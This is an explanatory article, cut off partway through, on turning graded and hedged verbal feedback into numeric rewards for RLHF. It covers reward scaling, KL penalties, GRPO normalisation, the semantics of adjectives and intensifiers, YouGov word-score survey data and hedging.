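# Converting Hedged and Graded Feedback in Words into Numeric Training Rewards

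## Why the size of a reward matters when feedback comes in words

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Many of those judgments are in ordinary language. For example, a user might respond to a chatbot's code with "Good start, but the code can be more efficient" (an example from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Most training methods can't use that sentence directly because they need a single number, perhaps 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone has to justify choosing 0.6 over 0.4 or 0.8. People who work on this problem draw on linguistics and survey research as well as machine learning.

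The reward is a number, and training makes answers that earn higher rewards more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In the standard method, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the policy's new answers. Developers can also prompt an existing large language model to do the grading, in which case it is called an LLM judge. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train on rewards from an LLM judge that scores each answer against a written rubric.

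A converter assigns a number to an evaluative comment, which is text in which a person says how good or bad an output is. The converter can be a list of words with scores attached, a trained classifier, or a language model.

The comment "I think this is a bit off" has unfavourable polarity, describes a small fault ("a bit") and shows that the speaker is not sure ("I think"). A converter has to recover polarity, size and certainty, and mistakes about each do different damage. Wrong polarity trains the policy towards what the person disliked. Wrong size with the right polarity is a subtler error, which misstates how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Certainty is easy to confuse with size. A firm "slightly wrong" and a tentative "completely wrong" could both be converted to −0.3, yet a developer might want to keep the firm remark at full weight and double-check the tentative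 one. Luo and colleagues think that a single number loses too much and train on the words themselves, as do Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, but most methods still require a number.

### Order and distance

Nearly all English speakers would agree that "excellent" is better than "good" and "good" is better than "mediocre", but the words don't specify how much better. A scale that fixes only the order is an ordinal scale. An interval scale also fixes the distances, so a step from 4 to 5 represents the same improvement as a step from 8 to 9, although the zero point and unit are set by convention, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Verbal comments supply an order, but training methods that maximise average reward treat the numbers as an interval scale, because an average depends on distances.

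The choice of zero point and unit does not affect how policies rank by average reward. Adding 10 to every reward raises every policy's average by 10, and tripling every reward triples every average. In general, replacing each reward r with ar + b, where a is positive, changes an average of m to am + b, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the relative spacing between rewards can change the ranking.

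Suppose policy A always earns the comment "good", while policy B earns "excellent" half the time and "mediocre" the other half. One source of numbers for these words is a YouGov survey, reported in *How good is “good”?* (Smith, 2018), in which Britons scored words from 0 to 10. The table compares the survey's average scores with two other sets of numbers that rank the words in the same order.

| Mediocre, good, excellent | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average |
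|---|---|---|---|
| 4.29, 6.92, 8.95 (survey) | 6.92 | 6.62 | A |
| 1, 2, 3 (ranks) | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | B |

The rows differ in how far up they place "good" between "mediocre" and "excellent". It sits 56% of the way up in the survey, 50% with ranks, and 33% in the last row. B overtakes A once its share of "excellent" answers exceeds that row's percentage. Shifting or rescaling the numbers doesn't change these percentages.

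The survey does not settle which row is right for training, because its respondents judged how positive a word is. A developer needs to know how many mediocre answers one excellent answer makes up for, and that depends on the job. Someone brainstorming slogans can throw the mediocre ones away and would probably prefer B, while someone asking about drug doses would want A.

One option is to use only the order of rewards and ignore the distances between them. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) object that learned behaviour is sensitive to the exact reward values and that designers often have no good grounds for choosing them. Their method records how often each action earns each rank, then estimates how likely one action is to earn a better rank than another, counting a tie as half a win. They converted the numeric rewards of standard simulated test problems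 into ranks, and on a number of those problems the ordinal methods performed about as well as the numeric ones.

The rule ranks the two policies as tied, since A beats B whenever B is mediocre and loses whenever B is excellent. They would still tie if B's bad half were dangerous instead of mediocre, which seems wrong for most uses. Zap and colleagues give a medical example of a problem with numeric rewards, in which enough cured patients can offset a dead one in the average. That is a good reason to take care over the bottom of the scale, but it hardly shows that distances on the scale are irrelevant. A developer who discards them is still making a choice about trade-offs, though the choice is less visible.

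### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Spacing would not matter if training could produce the excellent answer to every prompt, because any numbers in the right order would favour that outcome. In practice one policy has to answer all prompts with the same weights, and a change that lifts some answers to "excellent" may drag others down to "mediocre", which is the choice between A and B again. Developers also hold the policy close to its starting point on purpose. They train it to maximise

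$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

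This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the proof that the resulting policy, π\*, is the best one. The objective equals −β D_KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so that is where the objective is highest.

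To apply the formula to comments, suppose the starting model answers a prompt with a mediocre answer 50% of the time, a good one 40% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time. The solution depends on the rewards as follows:

| Rewards (mediocre, good, excellent) | β | Mediocre | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% |
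| 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 5.6% | 33.2% | 61.2% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 5.6% | 33.2% | 61.2% |
| 0, 1.13, 2 (survey spacing) | 1 | 20.2% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 0, 2/3, 2 (spacing of 0, 1, 3) | 1 | 24.8% | 38.6% | 36.6% |

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the result, because it multiplies every product by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, because exp(2r/β) equals exp(r/(β/2)). The scale of a converter's output therefore affects the strength of the penalty. If a team replaces a converter that outputs 0 to 1 with one that outputs 0 to 10 and leaves β unchanged, it cuts the effective penalty to a tenth.

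In the last two rows, the range stays at 0 to 2 and only the value of "good" changes. With the survey's spacing, the good answer ends up 20 percentage points more likely than the excellent one. With the spacing of 0, 1, 3, the difference is two points.

The spacing between rewards matters less as β gets very small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β goes to 0, all the probability gathers on the highest-reward answers among those the starting model could already produce. The order of the rewards would then be enough for any single prompt. But a developer who relies on this loses the penalty's protection, and if the converter misreads one sarcastic "excellent" as praise, nearly all the probability goes to the wrong answer.

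Rafailov and colleagues also prove, more generally, that adding an amount to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged if that amount depends only on the prompt, even if it differs between prompts. A reviewer who grades everything a point too kindly therefore doesn't change the best policy, provided that the same reviewer comments on every answer to the prompt. If a kind reviewer comments on one answer and a harsh reviewer on another, the difference in their leniency enters the rewards as if it were a difference in quality.

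### Comparing answers within a group

Many current training runs rescale rewards before using them. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same prompt several times. As Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

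The subtraction removes any shift and the division removes any positive scale factor, so doubling the rewards no longer acts like halving β. Huang and colleagues checked this on fixed groups of answers. When they tripled every reward and subtracted 2, the update had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 with the original, where 1 means the same direction.

The normalisation preserves the relative spacing of rewards. Suppose three answers in a group receive the comments "mediocre", "good" and "excellent". The survey's numbers give advantages of −1.27, +0.10 and +1.17. Ranks give −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the values 0, 1, 3 give −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34. Even though the comment is read correctly in every case, training pushes the "good" answer up slightly under the survey's numbers, not at all under ranks, and down under 0, 1, 3.

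The shared mean and standard deviation also spread scoring errors across a group. Huang and colleagues had the same grader score the same answers twice and found that a changed score for one answer altered the advantages of the whole group. Sometimes the two sets of scores produced opposing updates. A converter that misjudges one comment can therefore disturb the training signal from comments it read correctly.

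Normalisation is a particular problem for graded feedback because it hides how widely the rewards for each prompt vary. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. Suppose the comments on one prompt run from "good" to "very good" and those on another from "terrible" to "excellent". After division by the standard deviation, both groups carry the same total weight, although the commenters plainly saw larger differences in the second. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced for other reasons, omits this division. That restores the difference between the two groups, but it also means the converter's scale must again be chosen with care.

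If a developer keeps only the polarity of each comment and scores it 1 or 0, all the answers in a group can receive the same reward, which makes every advantage in the group zero. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer scores 1 and G is the number of answers. On a large set of maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, they put the rate at 44% for groups of eight. The rate would be higher for a chatbot that people mostly like. If 95% of its answers draw favourable comments, about two thirds of groups of eight would provide no training signal. Grades such as "fine" and "excellent" would still separate many of those answers.

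### Rewards from comparisons

Rewards can also come from choices between two answers, without anyone assigning numbers to words. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j as 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), where r_i and r_j are the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if r_i is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Lambert points out, only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Doubling the scores does change the predicted probabilities, so the choices also determine the scale. But the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which may not match how much better they think it is. If every reviewer thinks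 one answer is slightly better than another, the model infers a very large gap. If reviewers split 60 to 40 because most find an answer brilliant and the rest find it useless, the gap is only about 0.4. Reviewers who write "slightly better" have supplied the missing information, but a plain Bradley-Terry fit ignores it, and using it requires a loss function designed for ordered labels.

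## What numbers people and models attach to adjectives and intensifiers

People usually express a judgment with a gradable adjective, a word like "good" or "clear" that can apply to a greater or lesser degree. They often add an intensifier, such as "very" or "slightly", which raises or lowers that degree. A converter needs a number for each of these phrases. To justify the numbers, a developer can look at what linguists think the phrases mean and how people score them in surveys.

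### Thresholds and comparison classes

According to Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), a gradable adjective relates an object to a measurement, such as its cost for "expensive" or its height for "tall". Each adjective has a scale, which consists of a set of degrees, a dimension (such as cost or height) and an ordering. "Tall" and "short" have the same dimension and degrees but order the degrees in opposite directions.

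A bare adjective, with no "very" or "more than", compares the object's degree with a threshold. In simplified notation,

$$\text{“}x\text{ is }G\text{” is true when } m_G(x) > \theta_G(C)$$

where m_G(x) is the degree to which x has the property G, and θ_G(C) is the threshold. C is the comparison class, meaning the similar things that the speaker has in mind, and the threshold is typically some norm or average for that class. Kennedy and McNally use the Mars Pathfinder mission as an example. It cost little by the standards of space missions, so among space missions it was not expensive. In a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes, it was.

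On this account, "good" gives a lower bound on quality that depends on the comparison class. "Good for a first draft" specifies the class, but when a comment just says "good", the reader has to guess it. If first drafts average 4 on an editor's 0–10 scale and finished essays average 7, "good" means "above 4" for a first draft and "above 7" for a finished essay. A converter that gives "good" the same score in both cases rates the draft as highly as the finished essay.

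A wrong guess about the comparison class matters when the class changes between answers to the same prompt. For example, a user might write "good for a first try" about a chatbot's first answer and "good" about the revision. If everyone who comments on answers to one prompt has the same class in mind, a wrong guess mostly shifts all the scores together, which does not affect the best policy. The guess also matters for tracking progress, because reviewers who compare each answer with the model's other recent answers may go on writing "good" at the same rate while the model improves.

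### Scales with endpoints

Some scales have a top or a bottom. Kennedy and McNally test for these endpoints with modifiers such as "completely", "fully" and "100%", which only make sense if there is a maximum. Because antonyms run in opposite directions, the top of one adjective's scale is the bottom of its antonym's.

| Endpoints of the scale | Example pair | Sounds natural | Sounds odd |
|---|---|---|---|
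| none | tall, short | | completely tall, completely short |
| minimum only | bent, straight | fully straight | fully bent |
| maximum only | safe, dangerous | completely safe | completely dangerous |
| both | full, empty | 100% full, 100% empty | |

By the same test, "correct" and "perfect" have a top but "good" doesn't, since "completely good" is an odd comment on an essay. An adjective with an endpoint usually takes that endpoint as its threshold, whatever the comparison class. For example, a rod is straight only if it has no bend, and bent if it has any. "Correct for a first draft" sounds strange because a proof is either correct or not. This makes such words easier to convert, since a developer can give "correct" a similar score in many settings where "good" would need a different one each time.

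But people use these words loosely. Kennedy and McNally note that someone can call a theatre "empty" when a few people are sitting in it. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention* (2022), add that the theatre's owner could not use the word that way to a detective asking whether a suspect had been in the audience. A user in a hurry who writes "Perfect, thanks" is probably using "perfect" in a similarly loose way.

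The analysis of "very" that Kennedy and McNally adopt, which goes back to Klein and Wheeler, also explains why "very perfect" sounds wrong. "Very tall" compares a basketball player with only the tall players instead of all players, so the threshold rises to the average height of the tall ones. If quality in some class follows a bell curve and "good" means above average, then the threshold for "very good" is about 0.8 standard deviations above the average. The more quality varies within the class, the larger that step is in points. Similarly, in Kennedy and McNally's example, "very" adds far more money to the price of an expensive space station than to the price of expensive airport coffee.

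Under this rule, "very" has no effect on "perfect", because everything strictly perfect sits at the top of the scale, and so does the average of those things. Kennedy and McNally argue that speakers find a modifier odd when it has no effect. When people combine "very" with an endpoint adjective, they are using the adjective loosely, so a "very empty" restaurant has a few diners in it. A reviewer who calls an answer "very complete" may well think something is missing, but a converter that treats "very" as a boost would score that answer above one called "complete".

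### How a listener could infer the threshold

If the threshold for "good" is unspoken, it is puzzling that "good" communicates anything. Xiang and colleagues describe an answer by the researchers Lassiter and Goodman, who model the listener as inferring the threshold and the quality together. Writing q for quality and u for the comment,

$$P_L(q,\theta\mid u)\;\propto\;P_S(u\mid q,\theta)\,P(q)\,P(\theta)$$

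The left side is the listener's belief about each combination of quality and threshold after hearing the comment. P(q) is what the listener already believed about quality in the comparison class. P(θ) treats every threshold as equally likely in advance. P_S is the probability that a speaker would make the comment, and Lassiter and Goodman assume that speakers favour comments that are informative and cheap to produce:

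$$P_S(u\mid q,\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\lambda\,[\log P(q\mid q\geq\theta)-\mathrm{cost}(u)]\big)$$

for any quality that reaches the threshold. Here λ controls how strongly the speaker favours the better option. If the threshold were very low, "good" would be true of nearly everything, and a speaker would hardly bother to say it. If it were very high, "good" would be true of almost nothing, so the comment probably wouldn't apply. The listener settles on thresholds in between.

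A small example shows how the comparison class enters. Suppose quality comes in five levels and the speaker either writes "good" or writes nothing. Let λ be 4 and let writing "good" cost 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, while silence costs nothing. These settings are arbitrary, but the formulas then give the following beliefs:

| Class | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
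|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished essays, before any comment | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.00 |
| Finished essays, after "good" | 0.9% | 4.5% | 21.8% | 38.3% | 34.6% | 4.01 |
| First drafts, before any comment | 30% | 40% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 2.12 |
| First drafts, after "good" | 3.0% | 18.0% | 39.1% | 29.2% | 10.7% | 3.27 |

"Good" raises the estimate by about one level in each class, but from different starting points, so the two comments should get different numbers. It also leaves a wide range of levels possible, including a one-in-three chance that the finished essay is at the top level.

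Xiang and colleagues compared models of this kind with people's judgments. The models were better at predicting what people take a speaker to be communicating than when people consider the sentence true, and adding the endpoint conventions from semantic theory improved them. This is fairly encouraging for a converter, because the communicated information matters more there. But Xiang and colleagues illustrate the theory with properties such as length and straightness, which anyone can measure. To apply it to "good", a developer would need to know what commenters expected before they read the answer, and few feedback logs record that.

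The same framework offers an explanation of intensifiers. *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones* (Bennett and Goodman, 2015) links an intensifier's strength to its cost, meaning the effort of saying it. A listener who hears a phrase that took more effort than necessary infers that the speaker had a reason for using it. In the example above, doubling only the comment's cost raises the estimate for a finished essay from 4.01 to 4.54.

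### Intensifiers as multipliers

The psychologist Norman Cliff had proposed a much simpler rule in the 1950s. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for a "law of word mixture" that would predict how people rate a combination such as "very good" from its parts. His better-known paper, Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, gives the answer in its title. In symbols, if n is the neutral point of the scale and s is a phrase's score,

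$$s(\text{adverb + adjective}) = n + c_{\text{adverb}}\,\big(s(\text{adjective}) - n\big)$$

Under the multiplier rule, each adverb has a fixed factor c that multiplies an adjective's distance from neutral. A factor of 1.5 increases that distance by half, whether the adjective is favourable or unfavourable, and a factor of 0.5 halves it. Surveying all 800 combinations of 40 adjectives and 20 adverbs would be tedious, but the rule needs only 60 numbers and a neutral point.

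Cliff planned in 1955 that, if the relationship held for a number of words, he would redefine the class of words under study as all words that obeyed it. A law limited in this way can be accurate for those words and still be of little use for predicting the effect of a new adverb in a feedback log. *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups* (Cliff, 1960) later extended the work beyond American subjects.

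The usual classification of these adverbs comes from a 1985 reference grammar by Quirk and colleagues. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) summarises the grammar as dividing them into amplifiers and downtoners, each with further classes.

| Group | Class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers | maximizers | completely, absolutely |
| | boosters | very, awfully |
| Downtoners | approximators | almost |
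| | compromisers | fairly, rather, pretty |
| | diminishers | slightly, somewhat, a bit |
| | minimizers | hardly, barely |

Multiplication works best for boosters, with factors above 1, and compromisers, with factors between 0 and 1. It suits the other classes less well. "Almost" only makes sense with an endpoint, as in "almost perfect". "Hardly good" is a criticism, but multiplying the score for "good" by a factor between 0 and 1 can't make it unfavourable. Some adverbs also change class depending on the adjective. Especially in British English, "quite good" tends to mean fairly good, whereas "quite perfect" means completely perfect, so a single factor for "quite" can't cover both.

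The effect of a diminisher depends on the scale structure described above. Xiang and colleagues point out that "slightly" applies to adjectives whose scales have a minimum, such as "bent", so "slightly long" can only mean "slightly too long". A reviewer who calls an essay "slightly long" is therefore criticising it, but a converter that scores "long" as neutral and multiplies that score by a small factor will record no opinion.

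### What Britons told YouGov

The survey by YouGov, a British polling company, covers enough phrases to test the multiplier rule. As Smith explains, each respondent scored a selection of expressions, with 0 labelled "very negative" and 10 "very positive". The original list had 24 expressions, and YouGov later expanded it to 40. O'Callaghan, who reported the original results for the website IFLScience, puts the number of respondents at about 1,000. Their two articles give these British averages:

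| Range | Expressions and average scores |
|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | perfect 9.16, outstanding 9.11 |
| 8 to 9 | excellent 8.95, incredible 8.81, brilliant 8.77, superb 8.77, fantastic 8.74 |
| 7 to 8 | very good 7.90, really good 7.78, great 7.76 |
| 6 to 7 | good 6.92, above average 6.62 |
| 5 to 6 | OK 5.51, not bad 5.13, average 5.09 |
| 4 to 5 | mediocre 4.29 |
| 3 to 4 | below average 3.38 |
| 2 to 3 | bad 2.60 |
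| 1 to 2 | really bad 1.85, very bad 1.76, terrible 1.75, awful 1.72, appalling 1.34, abysmal 1.21 |

Even "perfect" did not average 10, and in the American version of YouGov's survey it averaged 8.75. This may be partly because people use the word loosely and partly because they are reluctant to choose the last number on a scale. A converter that assigns "perfect" the maximum reward therefore scores the word higher than the average respondent did.

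The strong words have similar scores. Five expressions of high praise score between 8.74 and 8.95, and "terrible", "awful" and "very bad" are within 0.04 of each other. The 0.02 gap between "great" and "really good" is too small to rank them, though O'Callaghan finds it odd that "great" scored lower.

"Bad" is 2.40 points below the middle of the scale (5) and "good" is 1.92 points above it, so "bad" is 25% further from the middle. Smith notes the same pattern when the two words are combined with "pretty", "really" and "very". A general tendency to score low doesn't explain the difference, because "below average" (3.38) and "above average" (6.62) are equally far from 5. The pattern reverses at the extremes, where "perfect" is 4.16 points above the middle and "abysmal", the lowest-scoring expression, is 3.79 below it. By these respondents' standards, a developer who scores "good" as +1 and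 "bad" as −1 overstates mild praise relative to mild criticism.

### Testing the multiplier rule

With neutral at 5, adding "very" moves "bad" from 2.40 points below neutral to 3.24 below, a factor of 1.35. If the same factor applied to favourable adjectives, "very good" would score 5 + 1.35 × 1.92 = 7.59, since "good" is 1.92 points above neutral. Respondents gave it 7.90, a factor of 1.51. "Really" shows the same discrepancy.

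| Adverb | Factor with "bad" | Factor with "good" | Prediction for "good" using the factor from "bad" | Surveyed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 1.35 | 1.51 | 7.59 | 7.90 |
| really | 1.31 | 1.45 | 7.52 | 7.78 |

The rule predicts that "very" will add 0.67 to the score for "good", about two thirds of the actual increase of 0.98. Whether the 0.31 difference matters depends on the training setup. Suppose a developer rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and sets β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.1. By the exponential formula in the previous section, the difference then changes the odds of a "very good" answer over a "good" one by a factor of about 1.36.

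The rule can still fit if the neutral point is below 5. With neutral at 4.59, "very" has a factor of 1.42 on both sides. For "really", the two sides agree at a neutral point of 4.61, with a factor of 1.37. The two adverbs need nearly the same adjustment, but they are close to synonyms, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The adjustment also makes "average" a mild compliment, which is hard to reconcile with the two thirds of respondents who scored it at exactly 5.

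Another rule fits these numbers about as well and leaves neutral alone. "Very" moves "bad" 32.3% of the way from its own score to the bottom of the scale, and it moves "good" 31.8% of the way from its score to the top. For "really" the figures are 28.8% and 27.9%. Using the percentages from "bad" to predict the scores for "good" gives 7.92 for "very good" and 7.81 for "really good", which miss by 0.02 and 0.03. This rule can't produce a score off the end of the scale, whereas even the smaller factor of 1.35 would put "very excellent" at 10.33. (People rarely write "very excellent", but they do write "really excellent".)

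This pattern was found after looking at the numbers, in only two adverbs and one pair of adjectives, and it may result as much from the 0–10 format as from English. Respondents who put "good" near 7 have only about three points left for everything better. The pattern also doesn't give a sensible value for "very average", because a rule that moves words towards an endpoint doesn't specify which endpoint to use for a word in the middle. The multiplier rule leaves the phrase near 5. Neither rule predicts that many English speakers use it as a put-down.

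The safest approach for a converter based on scores like these is probably to use the surveyed number for a whole phrase when one exists, and a rule only for combinations nobody has surveyed. Many sentiment analysers instead apply a fixed weight for each intensifier.

### Agreement on a word

Respondents can agree much more about one phrase than another, even when the two have similar mean scores. "Average" and "not bad" have means of 5.09 and 5.13, but Smith reports that 66% of respondents scored "average" at exactly 5, while only 33% did so for "not bad". "OK" was in between, with 46% at exactly 5 and a mean of 5.51. Smith concludes that "average" makes a much better midpoint for a survey scale. Two comments that a converter scores nearly the same can therefore differ in how much they reveal about what the writer thought. "Not bad" might express relief from one person and high praise from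 another who tends towards understatement.

The spread in respondents' scores is a particular problem with GRPO because it normalises rewards within each group. If four answers in a group of eight receive the comment "average" and the other four receive "not bad", the advantages are −1 and +1, even though the scores differ by only 0.04 points, far less than respondents disagree with one another. A developer can prevent this by giving both phrases the same score. More generally, it makes sense to merge phrases when the difference between their average scores is small compared with people's disagreement about them, even though this will leave some groups in which every advantage is zero.

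Part of the spread probably comes from the survey's design. Respondents scored words without context, so each had to imagine a comparison class or do without one. Two people who would agree about a particular essay could still give "not bad" different scores because one was thinking of restaurants and the other of exam results. Seeing several words in a row might also have encouraged respondents to space their scores further apart. In practice, a commenter who writes "good" isn't scoring it alongside other words, and may be entirely satisfied with the work.

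### Language models and degrees

Linguists call that last possibility a scalar implicature, which is an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, such as from "likely" to "not certain". Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) point out in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* that adjectives differ in how readily they trigger such inferences. People tend to make the one from "likely", but they don't tend to infer "not excellent" from "good". The survey's two-point gap between "good" and "excellent" may thus exaggerate the difference between two answers that received those comments.

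Lin and colleagues tested eight models, from the small text encoder BERT to GPT-4, on both kinds of knowledge. In one test, a model completed phrases of the form "warm, if not …", and was marked correct if any of its five most likely words belonged to the same scale. GPT-4 was the best model overall, succeeding on 54%, 27% and 50% of items in three datasets. Lin and colleagues concluded that the models held rich information about which adjectives belong together and which are stronger, but were poor at predicting which adjectives lead people to draw the implicature. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The two abilities are still worth testing separately, because a model can correctly rank "excellent" above "good" and still be too quick to infer that "good" means "not excellent".

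Tabach's experiment, from May 2026, comes closer to what a converter does, because the model had to turn a word into a number. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the instruction "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation" and set the share of time through a software tool. Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", with 30 fresh runs for each. With the model's sampling randomness turned off, the ten words produced only five distinct median outputs:

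| Word | Median share of time |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | between 60% and 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The rank correlation between the outputs and Tabach's intended order was 0.845, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model distinguished weak words from strong ones but did not separate the weak words from each other, and it placed "moderately" below "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have interpreted "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate. More random sampling made the outputs vary more but barely changed the correlation, which was 0.834.

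Tabach then told the model the current share and asked it to increase that share by each of the ten words. The starting share now mattered far more than the word overall. Considered alone, the starting share accounted for 78.2% of the variation in the ranked outputs, and the word for 7.9%. But the word mattered more when the starting share was 25% or lower, accounting for 65.3% of the variation, compared with 12.5% for the starting share. Between 32% and 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting share for 88.0%. At a starting share of 75%, the median output was 80% for all ten words.

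At 89%, the weaker words still produced small increases, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, because the model replied in text instead of using the tool. The same happened with "dramatically" in 29 of 30 runs. "Drastically", which Tabach placed in the same tier, usually raised the share to about 91%.

Steps can reasonably shrink near the end of the scale, and the survey respondents' use of "very" follows a similar pattern. It is less reasonable for all differences between words to disappear at 75%, when a quarter of the scale is still free. The closest parallel in feedback is a comment on a revised answer, such as "slightly better" or "much better". If a developer gives a model the old score along with such a comment and asks for a new score, the old score could affect the result much more than the comment does. A "much better"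 answer may also still be bad, just as Kim can be much taller than Lee when both are very short, an example from Kennedy and McNally.

Tabach tested one model in one artificial setting, using only requests for an increase. The words were instructions about an amount, not praise or blame, so the experiment doesn't show how the same model would score "slightly disappointing". Tabach also chose the intended order of the words, and only three of the ten appear in Quirk's lists. He included no control without an intensifier, so 50% could be the model's response to any request for more. He had no human answers to the same task, though he plans to collect them. People might treat "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" as interchangeable too, in which case giving them one number would be correct.

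A developer can use phrases that people have already scored to run a similar check on any model that converts comments into numbers. Survey respondents clearly distinguished "good", "very good" and "excellent" but not "great" and "really good", so the model departs from their judgments if it gives the first three the same number or the last two very different numbers.

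## Reading hedges, negation and understatement

Surveys can supply numbers for direct phrases such as "good" and "very bad", but reviewers often soften their criticism with phrases such as "somewhat wrong", "I think it's wrong" or "not terrible". Simply shrinking the score for every such phrase would be a mistake, because "somewhat" describes a smaller fault, whereas "I think" may express doubt or only politeness.

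### Hedges on degree and hedges on commitment

In *Hedges*, the linguist Lakoff (1973) applied the term "hedge" to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", including "very". Many later writers use the term only for wording that weakens a claim.

Lakoff treats truth as a matter of degree. By his rough estimate, an American man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3, a man of 5'11" to degree 0.8, and a man of 6'3" to degree 1. "Sort of tall" fits men of middling height best and stops applying to the tallest. Lakoff borrows a formula for this from Lotfi Zadeh, who developed fuzzy set theory. If F is the degree to which the plain adjective applies, then

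$$\text{sort of }F=\min\big(g(F),\,g(1-F)\big),\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 0.25\\ 1-2(1-\sqrt{x})^2 & x>0.25\end{cases}$$

On Zadeh's curve, "sort of wrong" is true to degree 0.83 for an answer that is wrong to degree 0.5, 0.40 for an answer wrong to degree 0.8, and zero for a completely wrong answer. Zadeh did not intend the exact numbers to be taken seriously, but the shape of the curve is useful. "Sort of wrong" rules out both a complete failure and a flawless answer, so a converter should give it a middling negative score.

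"I think it's wrong" works differently, because the fault could be of any size. Lakoff mentions such phrases only briefly, crediting the linguist Robin Lakoff with observing that "I suppose", "I guess" and "I think" produce a hedged assertion. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit and called the two types approximators and shields. An approximator changes the claim itself, while a shield shows how far the speaker is committed to it. *Hedging*, an overview of the research from the European University Viadrina, gives the examples "His feet were sort of blue" for an approximator and "I think his feet were blue" for a shield.

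This suggests that converters should change the size of the reward for an approximator, because it changes what the reviewer reports about the answer. For a shield, they should reduce the comment's weight, because the reported fault is the same but the report is weaker evidence.

### One comment and nine comments

The choice between size and weight can make no difference to a single comment and a large difference to several. Suppose a developer scores answers on a scale where 0 is neutral and reads "wrong" as −10. Before seeing any comments, the developer's beliefs about an answer's true score follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. Each comment is a measurement of that score with some random error. If n independent comments all report the score x, and each has error variance σ², the best estimate is

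$$\hat{s}=\frac{25\,n}{25\,n+\sigma^2}\;x$$

An unhedged comment might score −10 with an error variance of 25. If the same comment includes "I think", the developer could treat the hedge as extra noise, keeping the score at −10 but raising the variance to 75. Or the developer could halve the score to −5 and leave the variance at 25.

| How the developer reads the comment | 1 comment | 3 comments | 9 comments | Limit |
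|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's wrong" as noise (−10, variance 75) | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| "I think it's wrong" as a halved score (−5, variance 25) | −2.5 | −3.75 | −4.5 | −5 |
| "It's wrong" (−10, variance 25) | −5 | −7.5 | −9 | −10 |

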